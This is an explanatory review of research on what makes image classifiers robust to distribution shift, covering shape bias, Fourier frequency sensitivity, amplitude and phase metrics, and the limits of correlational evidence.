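If a network assigns 200 images to their shape class, 600 to their texture class and 200 to some other class, its shape bias is 0.25. People average 0.96, while a standard ResNet-50 scores 0.21.

Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer reveals the class. The network learned to rely more on shape and became more robust, so they argued that increasing shape bias improves robustness. But the repainted images also vary in colour and fine detail, so the improvement could have come from this variation or from the shape bias.

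*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) describes a later experiment in which researchers designed an augmentation that increased shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions. A stronger shape bias is therefore not enough for robustness, though it might still help combined with something else.

Vision transformers provide another counterexample, though only a correlational one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers with 32×32 patches chose the correct shape more often than those with 16×16 patches, but did no better on clean images, corruptions or renditions.

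### Shape bias in 48 versions of ResNet-50

Earlier studies often compared networks with different architectures, so a correlation between shape bias and robustness could have come from the architecture. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this by testing 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, none of which used external data. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, difficult photographs, corrupted images, renditions, stylised images and PGD attacks.

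Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, it had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on renditions and stylised images, which is plausible because these images lack the usual textures. It did not correlate significantly with accuracy on corrupted images or difficult photographs.

In the adversarially trained networks, by contrast, accuracy first rose and then fell as shape bias increased. Accuracy on renditions and under attack peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. The strength of the training attack also changed along this curve, so it could explain both the shape bias and the accuracy. Apart from the attack, these networks had nearly identical settings, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of more varied networks would be.

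### Fourier sensitivity maps

Another explanation concerns spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of low and high frequency. To make a Fourier sensitivity map, researchers add one wave pattern $U_{i,j}$ at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde x=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $v$ is a fixed strength and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The network's error rate on these images sets the colour of one point on the map, with low frequencies at the centre and high frequencies towards the edges.

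*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports from such maps that ordinary networks are sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, while adversarially trained networks are sensitive to low frequencies. This fits the finding that adversarial training helps with noise but hurts in fog.

Noise and fog affect different frequencies. Independent pixel noise has the same power at every frequency, whereas the power of a natural image falls roughly with the square of the frequency. At ten times the frequency, the image has about a hundredth of the power while the noise has the same power, so noise obscures fine detail first.

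For uniform fog that lets through a share $t$ of the light from a scene $R$ and adds light of brightness $A$, the change in the image is

$$\big[tR+(1-t)A\big]-R=(1-t)(A-R)$$

Since $A$ is constant, this change contains the same mix of frequencies as the scene, mostly low ones. ImageNet-C's fog also adds smooth cloud patterns, which are mostly low-frequency too.

### Changing a network's frequency sensitivity

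Fog mainly affects an image's low frequencies, but a network's sensitivity to those frequencies does not fully explain its robustness to fog. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but less accurate in fog, with 46.3% accuracy at the highest severity.

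Changing the proposed cause in this experiment had the opposite of the expected effect. The paper suggests that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images carry most of their information at low frequencies. Another possible reason, based on the fog equation, is that real fog lowers the scene's contrast, whereas added noise leaves it unchanged and so doesn't train the network on faint objects.

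Gavrikov and Keuper instead tested frequency use by removing either high or low frequencies from the ImageNet images and dividing each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its clean accuracy. Across all 48 networks, accuracy on images with only low frequencies correlated meaningfully with robustness to attacks but not with performance on the other kinds of test.

Accuracy on images with only high frequencies correlated positively, and moderately to strongly, with every group of tests except attacks, where the correlation was negative. This is surprising, since people can hardly recognise such images. But much of the correlation came from the difference between networks that could use high frequencies a little and those that couldn't use them at all. Beyond that point, the gains levelled off or reversed. Even the best network classified only 9% of these images correctly on average.

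They also measured the critical band, the range of frequencies in which added noise most disrupts recognition. People use a band about one octave wide, while networks use a wider one. The band's centre did not correlate significantly with any of the tests. Its width correlated with several, but there were many outliers, and the adversarially trained networks drove some of the trends. These results are all correlations, so they do not show what changing a network's critical band would do.

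### Amplitude, phase and the search for one metric

The frequency content of an image has two parts. Amplitude gives the strength of each wave pattern, and phase gives its position. Phase carries most of the information about edges and objects, so changing the amplitude usually leaves a picture recognisable. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, used this to build new measures of sensitivity. They gradually replaced the amplitude $a_0$ of one image with the amplitude $a_1$ of another, keeping the first image's phase $p_0$:

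$$x_\lambda=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\big[(1-\lambda)a_0+\lambda a_1\big]e^{ip_0}\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 in 100 steps, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into an image. A similar procedure changes the phase and keeps the amplitude. One score measures rapid fluctuations in the network's class probabilities over these steps, and another counts the steps before the network's top prediction changes.

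They tested 33 CLIP-based models and 33 others on ImageNet's shifted test sets. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on these sets that a linear fit explains from either clean accuracy or the phase fluctuation score.

| Test | CLIP: clean accuracy | CLIP: phase score | Others: clean accuracy | Others: phase score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
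| ImageNet-R | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

For the CLIP models, phase sensitivity was a much better predictor than clean accuracy on three of the five tests. For the other models, it was a poor predictor. Less fluctuation went with higher accuracy under shift among the CLIP models but with lower accuracy among the others. If smooth responses to phase changes caused robustness, we would expect the same direction in both groups.

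The 33 CLIP models are also not fully independent, because they are all weighted averages of the original and fine-tuned versions of only three networks. Many properties probably change smoothly as the weights move from one version to the other, so several could predict accuracy well without causing it.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also examined CIFAR-10 networks with 50% to 95% of their weights pruned. With standard pruning, clean accuracy explained 96% of the variation in accuracy under the brightness corruption and none under impulse noise. Among networks produced by another method, which prunes the random initial weights, higher clean accuracy was correlated with lower accuracy under Gaussian noise. They conclude that no known metric is consistently the best predictor, and describe their evidence as correlational.

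More recent work has added metrics without settling which layers and internal properties carry robustness. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* gives each frequency band a Shapley value and combines these values into a robustness score. The score correlates with published mean corruption errors (mCEs), but this evidence is again only correlational.

When Yang and colleagues froze or reset the early layers, the networks' internal properties changed together with their robustness, so these experiments come closer to a causal test. The networks made fewer errors when the added wave patterns had medium or high frequencies, and tests with shuffled image patches suggested that they relied more on overall shape. Their loss also changed more gently with the input. Because these properties all changed at once, the experiments can't show which of them, if any, made the networks more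 robust.
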